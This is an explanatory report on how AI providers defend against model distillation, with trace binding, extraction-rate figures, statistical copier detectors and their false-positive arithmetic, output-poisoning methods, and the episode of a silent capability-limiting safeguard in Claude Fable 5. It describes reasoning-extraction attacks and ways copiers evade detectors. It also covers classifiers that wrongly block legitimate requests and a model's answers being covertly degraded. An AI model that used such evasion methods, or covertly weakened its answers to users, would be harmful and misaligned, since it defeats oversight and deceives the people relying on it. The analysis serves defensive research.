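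Even a 99% cut may leave a large copier with enough traces. If each of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had yielded a trace, 1% would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Some copiers may also have switched to other models. According to 许, Anthropic warns that attackers will turn to models with weaker protection unless other companies build similar defences.

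In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier requests was 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei and DoNews. DoNews adds that the rate for the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Reasoning from earlier requests is now harder to extract than reasoning from the current request, though it used to be easier. This fits the design of the defences, because binding protects only the earlier traces.

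The success rate per attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once at a 0.9% success rate, and an 18% chance at 0.2%. OpenAI would have to notice and stop the attacker before an attempt succeeded.

The rates are also averages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) describes the fall to 0.2% as an average over internal tests, and DoNews mentions six attack models. An average of 0.9% over six attack models could mean that five never succeeded and the sixth, which a copier would use, succeeded 5.4% of the time.

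OpenAI's tests also don't cover attackers who invent a method after seeing the new defences, or copiers who don't want the hidden reasoning. Neither O'Shei nor DoNews says how much of a trace an attacker had to recover for an attempt to count as a success. The comparison is between two whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training, classifiers or binding.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's could improve because the company banned many accounts, even if each attempt worked as well as before. OpenAI's could improve even as copiers stole more reasoning, if they made enough attempts. A provider that wants to know whether its defences work should collect both kinds of figure.

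### What the defences cost developers

Binding causes the most visible trouble because ordinary software also edits conversations. When a conversation gets too long, many programs replace the older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic thinks this is probably the most common reason developers have to change their code. Programs that insert reminders into earlier turns or change the list of tools partway through a session can also get errors. Anthropic offers its own compaction and a way to change tools without editing earlier turns, but both are still in beta. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

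Developers who choose to drop traces instead of getting errors may end up paying more for output. Anthropic doesn't charge for a dropped trace, but it charges for a trace kept in the conversation at the input price. Without its earlier reasoning, though, the model may have to work out the same things again, and Anthropic warns that output tokens can rise significantly. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, dropping a 5,000-token trace saves the price of 5,000 input tokens, but generating it again costs five times that. Anthropic recommends dropping traces only as a stopgap.

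Some developers lose traces without editing anything. After Claude refuses a request, the developer's software may hand the conversation to another model, and none of the permitted substitutes can read the first model's reasoning. The same can happen when software routes each request to the cheapest suitable model. The loss is temporary if the developer keeps the whole conversation, because the original model can read its traces again when the conversation returns to it.

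The rule is more difficult for developers who have to delete something from a conversation. If a customer pastes in a password and the developer removes it, the developer must also remove every reasoning trace that came after it. Claude then continues without that reasoning, which can make the rest of the session slower and more expensive.

Binding also benefits customers. On models that tie traces to accounts, an outsider with a leaked transcript can't use another account to recover private information from its traces. Leaving earlier turns unchanged lets the API reuse work it has already done, which reduces costs and response times.

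Classifiers cost developers money when they block legitimate requests. At the maximum error rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends a million legitimate requests would have 1,000 of them blocked and would still pay for them. An agent that makes 200 requests in one task would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because similar prompts tend to set off the same filter. Most customers would then have less than 0.1% of their requests blocked, while a few whose work resembles extraction would have many more blocked. Claude can also refuse someone who asks for its internal reasoning only to check a calculation. The API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction", and Anthropic advises developers to read the summary instead.

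The defences also cost Anthropic money. It reports that it turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic from distillers, and calls the lost revenue meaningful. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $15 million, though much of the traffic would have been cheaper input tokens. Anthropic points out that this gives companies a reason to do nothing about copiers, who are also paying customers.

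The hardest drawback to quantify is the loss of a full record of the model's reasoning. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. On several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, customers can't avoid the expense by turning reasoning off. O'Shei accepts that a trace is not always reliable, but argues that it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong and can let someone stop the agent before it does damage. Outside evaluators lose the same evidence.

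Customers still have the summary, the record of tool calls and, on some Claude models, short progress updates that the model writes between tool calls. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the record will show when. The cause may be a single sentence of reasoning in which the model misread an instruction, and the summary may omit that sentence. Withholding summaries too would deprive copiers of the material that helped Kopiczko and colleagues, but it would leave developers with even less information for diagnosing such errors.

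## Detecting copying in ordinary-looking traffic

To stop copiers from collecting ordinary answers, a provider has to tell them apart from customers. It can look for evidence in a single request, in an account's requests over time, or in a group of accounts that seem to belong together.

### Requests, accounts and groups

A single request rarely reveals that its sender is copying the model, unless it asks for something unusual, such as the hidden reasoning. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu and colleagues tested two methods that score each request separately. Given one request from a copier and one from a normal user, DATE would identify the copier's 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a request is from the centre of normal traffic, would identify it 70.1% of the time.

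An account's history contains more evidence. In February, Anthropic listed the typical signs of distillation: a massive volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and a focus on whatever is most useful for training a model. But a copier with thousands of accounts can spread its requests across them to keep the volume on each one low.

Links between accounts can expose such a copier. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, apparently to spread the load. Moonshot was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account. OpenAI found the July campaign through the structure of the prompts, which Johnson says matched a common extraction pattern. A usage limit would have missed the campaign because each user sent so few prompts.

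Once a provider has linked a group of accounts, it can ban them all when one is exposed. 新智元 reports that OpenAI does this. But shared payment details or network addresses also link strangers, such as students at one university or customers of one reseller, who could be banned for someone else's copying.

### PRADA and SEAT

Early detectors looked for people copying image classifiers. Many copiers at the time started with a few real images and made slightly altered versions of them, which left unusual patterns in the distances between queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and Marchal, 2018) looks for these patterns in each account's queries. It measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier one, uses the Shapiro-Wilk test to check how closely these distances follow a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

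PRADA detected every earlier attack that Juuti and colleagues tried, with no false positives. But *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a later defence, points out that PRADA depends on the copier mixing two kinds of query. A copier who sends only natural images may produce distances that look normal.

SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) looks for near-duplicate images instead. It uses a neural network trained to recognise when one image is an altered version of another, and flags accounts that send too many similar pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of normal accounts in its original tests. Copiers who knew about SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts to avoid it.

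Neither PRADA nor SEAT works on text without modification. When Liu and colleagues applied the original procedures to language-model queries, PRADA flagged 49.0% of copiers' streams and 51.6% of normal ones. SEAT flagged 15.0% and 14.3%, respectively. Someone copying a language model can ask thousands of different questions without needing to send slightly altered versions of the same one.

### Comparing a window of traffic with normal use

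Liu and colleagues' own detector compares a whole batch of requests, called a window, with normal traffic. The window can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. A small language model turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then calculates a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

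MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The x's are m normal requests and the y's are the n requests in the window. The function k measures the similarity of two requests, from nearly 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the result is close to zero.

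Take a tiny window with invented similarities. The normal requests are about a cover letter, a wilting basil plant and a spreadsheet, and their average similarity is 0.2. The window contains three questions about the blood thinner warfarin: which drugs interact with it, which foods affect it and how the dose changes with age. Their average similarity is 0.8. The average between the two sets is 0.15, so

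MMD² = 0.2 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.7

A window of unrelated everyday requests whose average similarity is 0.2, both to each other and to the normal set, would score 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.

The real test used windows of 1,500 requests. The detector compares each window with 20 random sets of normal requests and averages the scores. To set the alarm threshold, it compares 1,000 pairs of normal sets and takes the score that 95% of the pairs stay below, so the provider needs no examples of copying. This threshold should flag about 5% of normal windows, and it flagged 5.3% when the detector used one comparison set instead of 20. Averaging over 20 sets removes much of the random variation and lowers the rate to 0.3%.

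The researchers tested 14 pairings of copiers' queries with normal ones. The copiers' queries were medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, or text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included real ChatGPT conversations about medicine, film reviews, news and questions about a passage. Some windows mixed the two kinds, as they would if a copier hid among other users. The table gives the percentage of windows that each method flagged, with PRADA and SEAT adapted to text:

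| Method | Normal windows | 5% copier | 10% copier | 25% copier | All copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

These are good results, but the normal windows were easier to recognise as normal than real accounts' traffic would be. The researchers drew them at random from the same collection as the comparison sets. In the film-review tests, for example, the detector compared film reviews with more film reviews, while the copier sent text derived from Wikipedia. On a real service, a restaurant chain that only translates menus could differ from average traffic as much as a copier does. The 0.3% therefore doesn't measure how many honest accounts the detector would flag. A provider could instead compare each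 account with similar customers or, unless the account is new, with its own past traffic.

The detector also needs a clean sample of normal traffic, which is hard to guarantee when copying campaigns can last for months. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of the normal sample with copiers' queries, the detector flagged 62.7% of normal windows. When they replaced 10%, it flagged 93.9% of normal windows but missed every window in which 10% of the queries came from copiers, because those windows matched the contaminated sample. The researchers recommend starting with trusted traffic and controlling what enters the sample later.

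### How copiers avoid detection

A copier can get past checks on single requests by asking natural questions. To hide from a check on the whole account, the copier can mix in ordinary requests. If a share ρ of the window comes from the copier and the rest is normal, the expected score is

MMD²(mixed) = ρ² · MMD²(pure)

In the warfarin example, the score falls from 0.7 to 0.007 when the copier's share is 10%, and to 0.00175 when it is 5%. Random differences between normal windows are roughly inversely proportional to window size, so a provider needs a window about four times as large to detect half the share. In tests on five of the pairings, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 requests raised the detection rate at a 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%.

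A copier who keeps useful requests to 5% of its traffic must send 19 cover requests for every useful one. Collecting 800,000 useful answers would therefore take 16 million requests, though the cover requests could be short and cheap. A reseller gets its cover for free, because other customers pay for the requests that surround the copier's.

A copier can also choose less conspicuous questions. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this against a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% with one method and 78% with the other, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. Guessing would get about half right, so the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. The researchers warn that a stronger copier might do better. Such a copier could start with a larger pool of questions and choose those that resemble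 normal traffic.

A copier can evade a test that needs a large window of requests by spreading its requests over many accounts. At fewer than six requests a day, one of Moonshot's accounts would take about nine months to fill a window of 1,500. The provider can pool requests from accounts that share a payment method, a network or a prompt template. It should link these accounts before running the test, because a copier's share of all traffic may be far below 5%.

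Copiers can disguise their accounts by using separate payment cards, home internet connections and varied timing. They have more trouble disguising what they ask about, because they need many answers on the subjects they want to teach their model. But if they forward their own customers' requests, even the subjects look natural. The provider then has to look for signs that an account is serving many people, and the account of any honest company that has built a chatbot on the API shows the same signs.

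### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent accounts if copiers are rare. As an illustration, suppose a provider has one million accounts, and 100 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else finds

- 100 × 90% = 90 copiers
- 999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000 innocent accounts

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are correct. At the 0.3% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured, about 3,000 innocent accounts would be flagged, and about 3% of flags would be correct.

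A second check can greatly increase the share of flags that are right. Suppose it also catches 90% of the copiers that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent accounts. That leaves 81 copiers and 10 innocent accounts, so 89% of the remaining flags are right. But the second check has to use different evidence from the first. If both look for repetitive prompts, a company that runs benchmarks will probably fail both. If the second check wrongly flags half the remaining innocent accounts, 500 of them stay on the list and only 14% of flags are right.

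Evidence across accounts can be stronger still. Suppose the million accounts fall into 50,000 groups of 20, linked by payment or network, and the copiers fill five of these groups. The provider acts only when the first detector flags at least three accounts in a group. If errors are independent, the chance of this happening to an innocent group is about one in a million:

(20 × 19 × 18 / 6) × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000011

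The provider would almost certainly catch all five copier groups and would flag only 0.06 innocent ones on average. In reality, errors aren't independent. Twenty students doing the same assignment on a university network could all trigger the detector, and a provider that bans whole groups would lock them all out.

A provider also has to specify what its error rate measures. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's protection of Claude's reasoning. That is a share of legitimate traffic, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.1% of accounts in the example. An honest customer who sends enough requests will probably trigger a false alarm eventually, so a provider that bans accounts after a single alarm would be most likely to wrongly ban its heaviest users.

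Human review is manageable by comparison. At half an hour each, checking all 1,090 flagged accounts would take one person 545 hours, or about 14 working weeks. Liu and colleagues recommend human review before enforcement and a clear way to appeal.

### Legitimate work that looks like copying

Some customers are especially likely to be among the thousand. Their work needs many similar requests, and they save every answer:

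| Work | Resemblance to copying | Evidence that could help clear the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs | Thousands of exam-style questions, often asked several times | The same questions return after each change to the customer's software |
| Generating synthetic data | Long, varied answers to requests built from a template | A use that doesn't involve training a model, such as fake invoices for testing accounting software |
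| Bulk grading | One scoring scheme applied to thousands of texts | The texts come from students or customers, not from a model in training |
| Academic surveys | One question in many wordings, languages or invented identities | A study plan that fixes the number of requests in advance |

None of this evidence is conclusive. Copiers use public test questions too, and anyone can write a study plan. Synthetic data is the hardest case because identical requests may be allowed or forbidden depending on how the customer uses the answers. Anthropic's usage policy forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, according to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), a report published on a German technology site.

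KIberblick describes what may be a false accusation. On 24 November 2026, an anonymous Hacker News user wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The company reportedly trains no models but runs automated benchmarks whenever it changes its AI settings, and the user suspected that these had prompted the accusation. The user did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later, so outsiders cannot verify the account. A 24-hour deadline would be hard for a small company to meet if its only engineer were away.

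Several commenters suggested that someone had stolen the company's API key. That is plausible, since customers often accidentally leave keys in public code or apps. In Anthropic's September threat report, one criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. In the same group of cases, an attacker used a stolen AI key for about three weeks while breaking into other organisations. The attacker wasn't copying a model, but the traffic would still have appeared under the victim's name.

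KIberblick advises customers to use separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks, and to keep their own records of how each key is used. A company can then show that the suspicious traffic came from its test software, or that none of its programs sent it. Providers could help by telling the customer the key and dates in question, which reveals little about how the detector works.

### Identity checks and limits on new accounts

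A provider can also make it harder to open many accounts. OpenAI requires organisations that use its API to verify themselves with an identity document, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A reseller would therefore need 20,000 documents to verify 20,000 organisations within 90 days, plus more to replace any that OpenAI banned.

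Since 8 July, Anthropic's policy has let it ask consumers to prove their age or identity, and complex agent tasks are likely to trigger a check. Preventing copying is one reason, but 虎嗅网 also mentions child-protection laws and the need to hold someone responsible for what an agent does.

These checks don't stop people from using stolen keys, and a well-funded copier can pay people to verify accounts. They also burden honest users. A consultant who used one document to set up organisations for five clients would need 360 days. Some people have no accepted document, and others, such as a researcher studying government censorship, have good reason not to attach their name to their questions. Verification can reveal less about users if the company that checks the document passes on only the result. OpenAI's age checks work this way, so OpenAI learns only that the user is an adult.

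Limits on new accounts are simpler but can hurt evaluators more than copiers. If new accounts can send 100 requests a day, a copier who wants 800,000 answers in 30 days needs 267 accounts, which is few compared with the reported campaigns. An evaluator asking 10,000 questions five times each from one account needs 500 days. A limit strict enough to slow Moonshot's accounts would make the API useless to nearly everyone. The provider can raise the limit after a check, but the check takes time, and evaluators often want to test a model on the day it comes out.

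In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. Even a short delay or a request for documents may send small customers and students to a competitor.

### Sharing indicators between companies

Companies can look for campaigns that run across several providers by comparing indicators, or details that might identify the same operation, such as network addresses, payment details or prompt templates. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exchanging information on preventing distillation. Johnson reports that OpenAI also informed the Frontier Model Forum after the July campaign.

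Sharing account details with other companies reduces customers' privacy, but sharing a technical weakness does not. A prompt template may contain a customer's confidential instructions, and a payment record identifies a person or company. Companies can replace such details with hashes, which are codes that match whenever the originals match. Hashing gives weak protection to internet addresses in the older, still common format, because there are only about 4.3 billion possible addresses and a computer can hash them all to find a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but companies that hold the key still can.

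Mistakes also spread further when companies share indicators. KIberblick notes that many commenters advised the accused company to change providers. If Anthropic had passed on the company's details as those of a copier, the next provider might have suspected it too, without the company knowing why. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing an indicator only after a person has reviewed the case, giving it an expiry date and withdrawing it everywhere if an appeal succeeds. A provider that receives an indicator should treat it as a reason to look at the account more closely, because banning the account on that basis alone would repeat any error the first company made.

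## Altering or downgrading answers for suspected copiers

When a detector flags a request, the provider can refuse it, pass it to a weaker model and say so, or change the answer without telling anyone. A refusal gives a copier nothing to train on, but the copier also learns which request was flagged. A customer flagged by mistake also loses the answer, but knows it and can complain or switch providers.

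Fallback, which passes the request to a weaker model, is gentler. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, the latest Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time) answers instead and the user sees a notice. In the API, the default is a refusal that states the category, but developers can choose to have the weaker model answer.

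Fallback keeps a copier one model behind but doesn't prevent distillation, because the copier still gets answers from a strong model. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Anthropic's own distillation test used Opus 4.8 as the source model and produced a strong copy.

If the provider silently changes its answers, copiers keep paying for answers that are worse than they look, and so do customers flagged by mistake. To avoid this, researchers have looked for changes that spoil an answer as training data but leave it useful to a reader.

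### Choosing tokens that mislead a copy

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the source model picks each token. The provider doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small open model as a stand-in, called the proxy. For every possible next token, the method estimates whether training on that token would make the proxy better or worse at a task such as mathematics. It then makes the harmful tokens more likely:

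P(v) = (1/Z) · exp[log p(v)/τ + λ · Δ(v)]

- p(v) is the probability that the source model gives token v after the text so far.
- τ is the temperature.
- Δ(v) is the estimated harm to the proxy from training on v, and is negative if the training would help.
- λ sets the strength of the defence, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling.
- Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the source model gives three tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the temperature is 1, and the values of Δ are −1, 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, the probabilities become about 51%, 31% and 19%. At λ = 2, they become 9%, 24% and 67%, so the model usually outputs the token that was originally least likely. A large λ therefore makes the text worse for the reader as well as the copier.

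Calculating Δ directly would be hopelessly slow. For each token in the vocabulary, the provider would have to train the proxy on it for one step and then test the proxy again. Savani and colleagues avoid this with some calculus. For a very small training step, the change in the proxy's loss ℓ is proportional to

Δ(v) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log q(v; θ)

where θ stands for the proxy's weights and q(v; θ) for the probability it gives to token v. Each gradient (∇) lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The product is the same whichever gradient comes first, so instead of training the proxy on every token, the researchers move its weights once, by a tiny amount ε, in the direction that makes it worse at the task. They keep both versions and compare them:

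Δ(v) ≈ [log q(v; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log q(v; θ)] / ε

Running each version once gives Δ for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens that the worsened proxy favours more than the original does would push a copy in the same bad direction.

In the experiments, the source model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the copy was Llama-3.2-3B. Running the 3-billion-parameter proxy twice for every token adds nearly as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter source model itself uses, though the relative increase would be small for a large commercial model.

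The researchers compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which also makes traces worse to learn from. Raising the temperature enough to make the copy less accurate than the small model was before any copying cut the source model's own accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the source model still scored 70%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how long the damage lasts when a copier trains the copy further.

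### Retraining the last layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the source model, so it adds nothing to the cost of each answer. They retrain only the last layer. For each token, training reduces the quantity

L − λ · m · D

Here L is the ordinary loss, which keeps the model accurate. D is the KL divergence between the source model's probabilities and those of one or more proxies, and m is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer. (The published formula has a plus sign before λ, but the method is meant to increase D, which requires a minus.) The model learns to reason in ways that a small model would not predict, while only the ordinary loss trains its final answers.

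Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 100 steps on school mathematics problems. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | Source model | Llama-3.2-1B copy | Gemma-3-1B copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
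| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The copies perform much worse than the baseline, even on subjects outside the retraining data, but the paper defines that baseline in two different ways. If it is the small model before any copying, the copier ended up with a worse model than it started with. The copier may still have gained something if the baseline is instead a copy trained on unprotected answers.

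The right strength is also hard to find. The researchers used λ = 0.00003. A third of this value gave modest protection, and about three times the value they used reduced the accuracy of both the source model and the copy almost to zero.

Accuracy on final answers understates the loss to honest users. Li and colleagues show one failure in which the reasoning switches between languages and makes no sense, although the final answer is correct. In a typical success, the reasoning is coherent but full of expressions of doubt and redundant checks. These would make the solution harder for a student to follow, and a customer who pays by the token would pay for the extra text. The provider could limit the loss to honest users by storing two versions of the last layer and using the defensive one only for suspected accounts.

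### Rewriting the trace afterwards

A provider can also leave the source model alone and have a second model rewrite its reasoning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, instructed the second model to make each trace less useful for training while preserving its meaning and answer. They also used a language model to improve the instruction. It proposed new wordings, and they scored each by training several small models twice:

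score = average of (accuracy after original traces − accuracy after rewritten traces)

With the best instruction, copies scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH and were up to 61.3% less accurate than copies trained on the original traces. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training, a possible countermeasure, made the copies even worse.

The source model's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected mistakes. A commercial provider probably wouldn't see that gain. The source model had 7 billion parameters, and the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, had about 17 times as many. A company protecting its strongest model has no stronger one to do the rewriting, and a weaker rewriter might introduce errors. The provider also has to run a second model for each protected answer, and the customer has to wait for the source model to finish the trace.

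Ma and colleagues report that both earlier methods significantly reduced the source model's accuracy, which agrees with the trade-off that Savani and colleagues found. The same source model scored 88.76% on GSM8K without any alteration, so a drop to 70% would be a serious loss. Ma and colleagues' result conflicts with the small changes that Li and colleagues measured for their own method. That method is very sensitive to its strength setting, so a different setting could explain the disagreement.

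All three methods apply to visible reasoning, which the leading commercial APIs now withhold. A provider could use them on summaries or on the worked steps in ordinary answers. They can change less when the answer is a computer program, because the copier wants the program itself and any change that spoils it also spoils it for the customer. The published tests mostly use mathematics and multiple-choice questions, whose short final answers are easy to separate from the reasoning.

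Copiers may also notice the changes and discard the altered traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) looks for alterations that are harder to detect. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences that alter a model's output and concluded that such defences generally don't prevent distillation.

### Leading a copier towards useless knowledge

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defense that leaves the answers correct but tries to make the copier ask about the wrong things. It is aimed at copiers whose software reads each answer, picks out unfamiliar terms and asks about those next.

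The researchers first collected 1,500 true but obsolete or marginal topics for each of two fields, medicine and finance. One example is humoral pathology, the old theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They kept only topics that barely improved a small test model's scores. When the detector flags a session, the provider adds a sentence to each answer, mentioning one of these topics as a related idea. If the copier asks about it, the reply mentions three more.

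The source model was GPT-4.1 and the copy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 500 queries, the honeypot reduced the copy's average agreement with the source model from 44.0% to 37.8% across five medical, financial and legal tests. On one medical test, agreement fell from 62.3% to 54.1%.

Dai and Dong report no harm to honest users, because their detector flagged none of 8,242 benchmark questions. But they checked each question separately, while the detector's score rises during a session:

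score = 0.20 + 0.15 · a + 0.15 · f + min(0.35, 0.7 · n/B)

Here a is 1 if the question has at least eight tokens, f depends on words such as "define" and "explain", n is the number of questions so far, and B is the copier's total number of queries, which a real provider would have to guess. The detector flags a session when the score exceeds 0.6. With B = 500, a customer who always wrote at least eight tokens but used none of the listed words would be flagged after about 180 questions. Dai and Dong found that 95% of the scores for heavy honest users were 0.57 or lower, so those users presumably had shorter sessions. That would not protect an evaluator who sends a whole benchmark in one session.

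The extra sentence does only mild harm to a wrongly flagged customer, since it is true. But it could confuse a patient reading about a diagnosis, or break software that expects an answer in a fixed format.

The harm to a serious copier is mild too. Splitting the 500 queries among 20 sessions reduced the honeypot's effect on the medical test from 8.2 points to 1.1. The honeypot hardly affects copiers who prepare their questions in advance, including anyone who forwards their own customers' requests, because the answers don't change what they ask next.

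### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the only well-documented case of a major provider silently weakening its model's answers, and the weakening did not target distillation. Anthropic's launch post listed classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, and promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same day that Fable routed some distillation requests to a weaker model.

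Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard that the launch post did not mention. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the software that trains them or designing AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a blog post from the following day, reproduces the original section. Anthropic wrote that, unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, this one "will not be visible to the user". Fable would answer the request itself, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by modifying the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, or using a lightly retrained version.

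Some press reports confused the two safeguards. For example, WinBuzzer (2026) attributed the backlash to "invisible Claude Fable 5 anti-distillation safeguards". The two are easy to confuse because both affect competitors and Anthropic has since replaced the original text. But the revised system card also supports the original wording. Its list of changes identifies the replaced safeguard as the one for frontier model development, and distillation has its own entry among the classifiers.

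Anthropic estimated that the silent safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic each and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, Anthropic would have weakened the answers to at least about 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they sent much more traffic than average.

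Interfering with a running model can also have side effects. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and signs of distress. The released version did not increase those signs.

The reaction was fast and hostile, and Goldman (2026) quotes several critics in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

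Some of this anger was about withholding the ability at all, so making the safeguard visible would not have resolved it. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, even frustrating ones, and called the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* sets out the objections to secrecy in more detail. Users who don't know a filter has wrongly flagged them can't report it, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier filters. Anthropic could also expand the safeguard without outsiders noticing. Safety researchers do much of the same work as companies that build frontier models. The researchers the blogger had spoken to could not tell whether the safeguard would affect them, and were reluctant to use Fable at all. A failed experiment might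 mean that the idea was bad, or that the safeguard had weakened Fable's answers.

Anthropic reversed the decision within about two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which had allowed it to release Fable quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal.

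Anthropic told Goldman that the change might mean more false positives for users while the company refined the classifiers. A reader soon described one in a comment under the blog post. The reader had asked Fable to check and repair some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and Opus 4.8 had answered instead. The reader thought Opus's work was good and would not have known about the switch without the notice.

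### When hiding the response is justified

Anthropic is right that visible refusals make a filter easier to probe. An attacker can send many versions of a prompt, see which ones are refused and keep adjusting until one gets through. If the filter triggers a slightly worse answer instead, the attacker gets almost no indication that the prompt was caught.

The size of this advantage depends on how many requests the attacker can make. Suppose a silent safeguard reduces the model's success rate on a set of programming tasks from 80% to 70%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference takes about 290 tasks from the suspect account and 290 from an unaffected one. Repeating this test for every version of a prompt would slow an attacker down. But a copier who only wants to know whether an account still gives full-quality answers can easily make 580 requests, as long as it has another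 account that it knows to be unaffected. A small customer has neither a second account nor 580 tasks with known answers, so honest users may find a silent change harder to detect than large copiers do.

The US agencies that accused Chinese companies of distillation later advised providers to alter suspected copiers' answers subtly and secretly. One advantage over a ban, which a copier can evade by opening another account, is that a copier who trains on the altered answers may lose weeks of work and the cost of a training run. The copier may then also distrust the rest of the data it collected.

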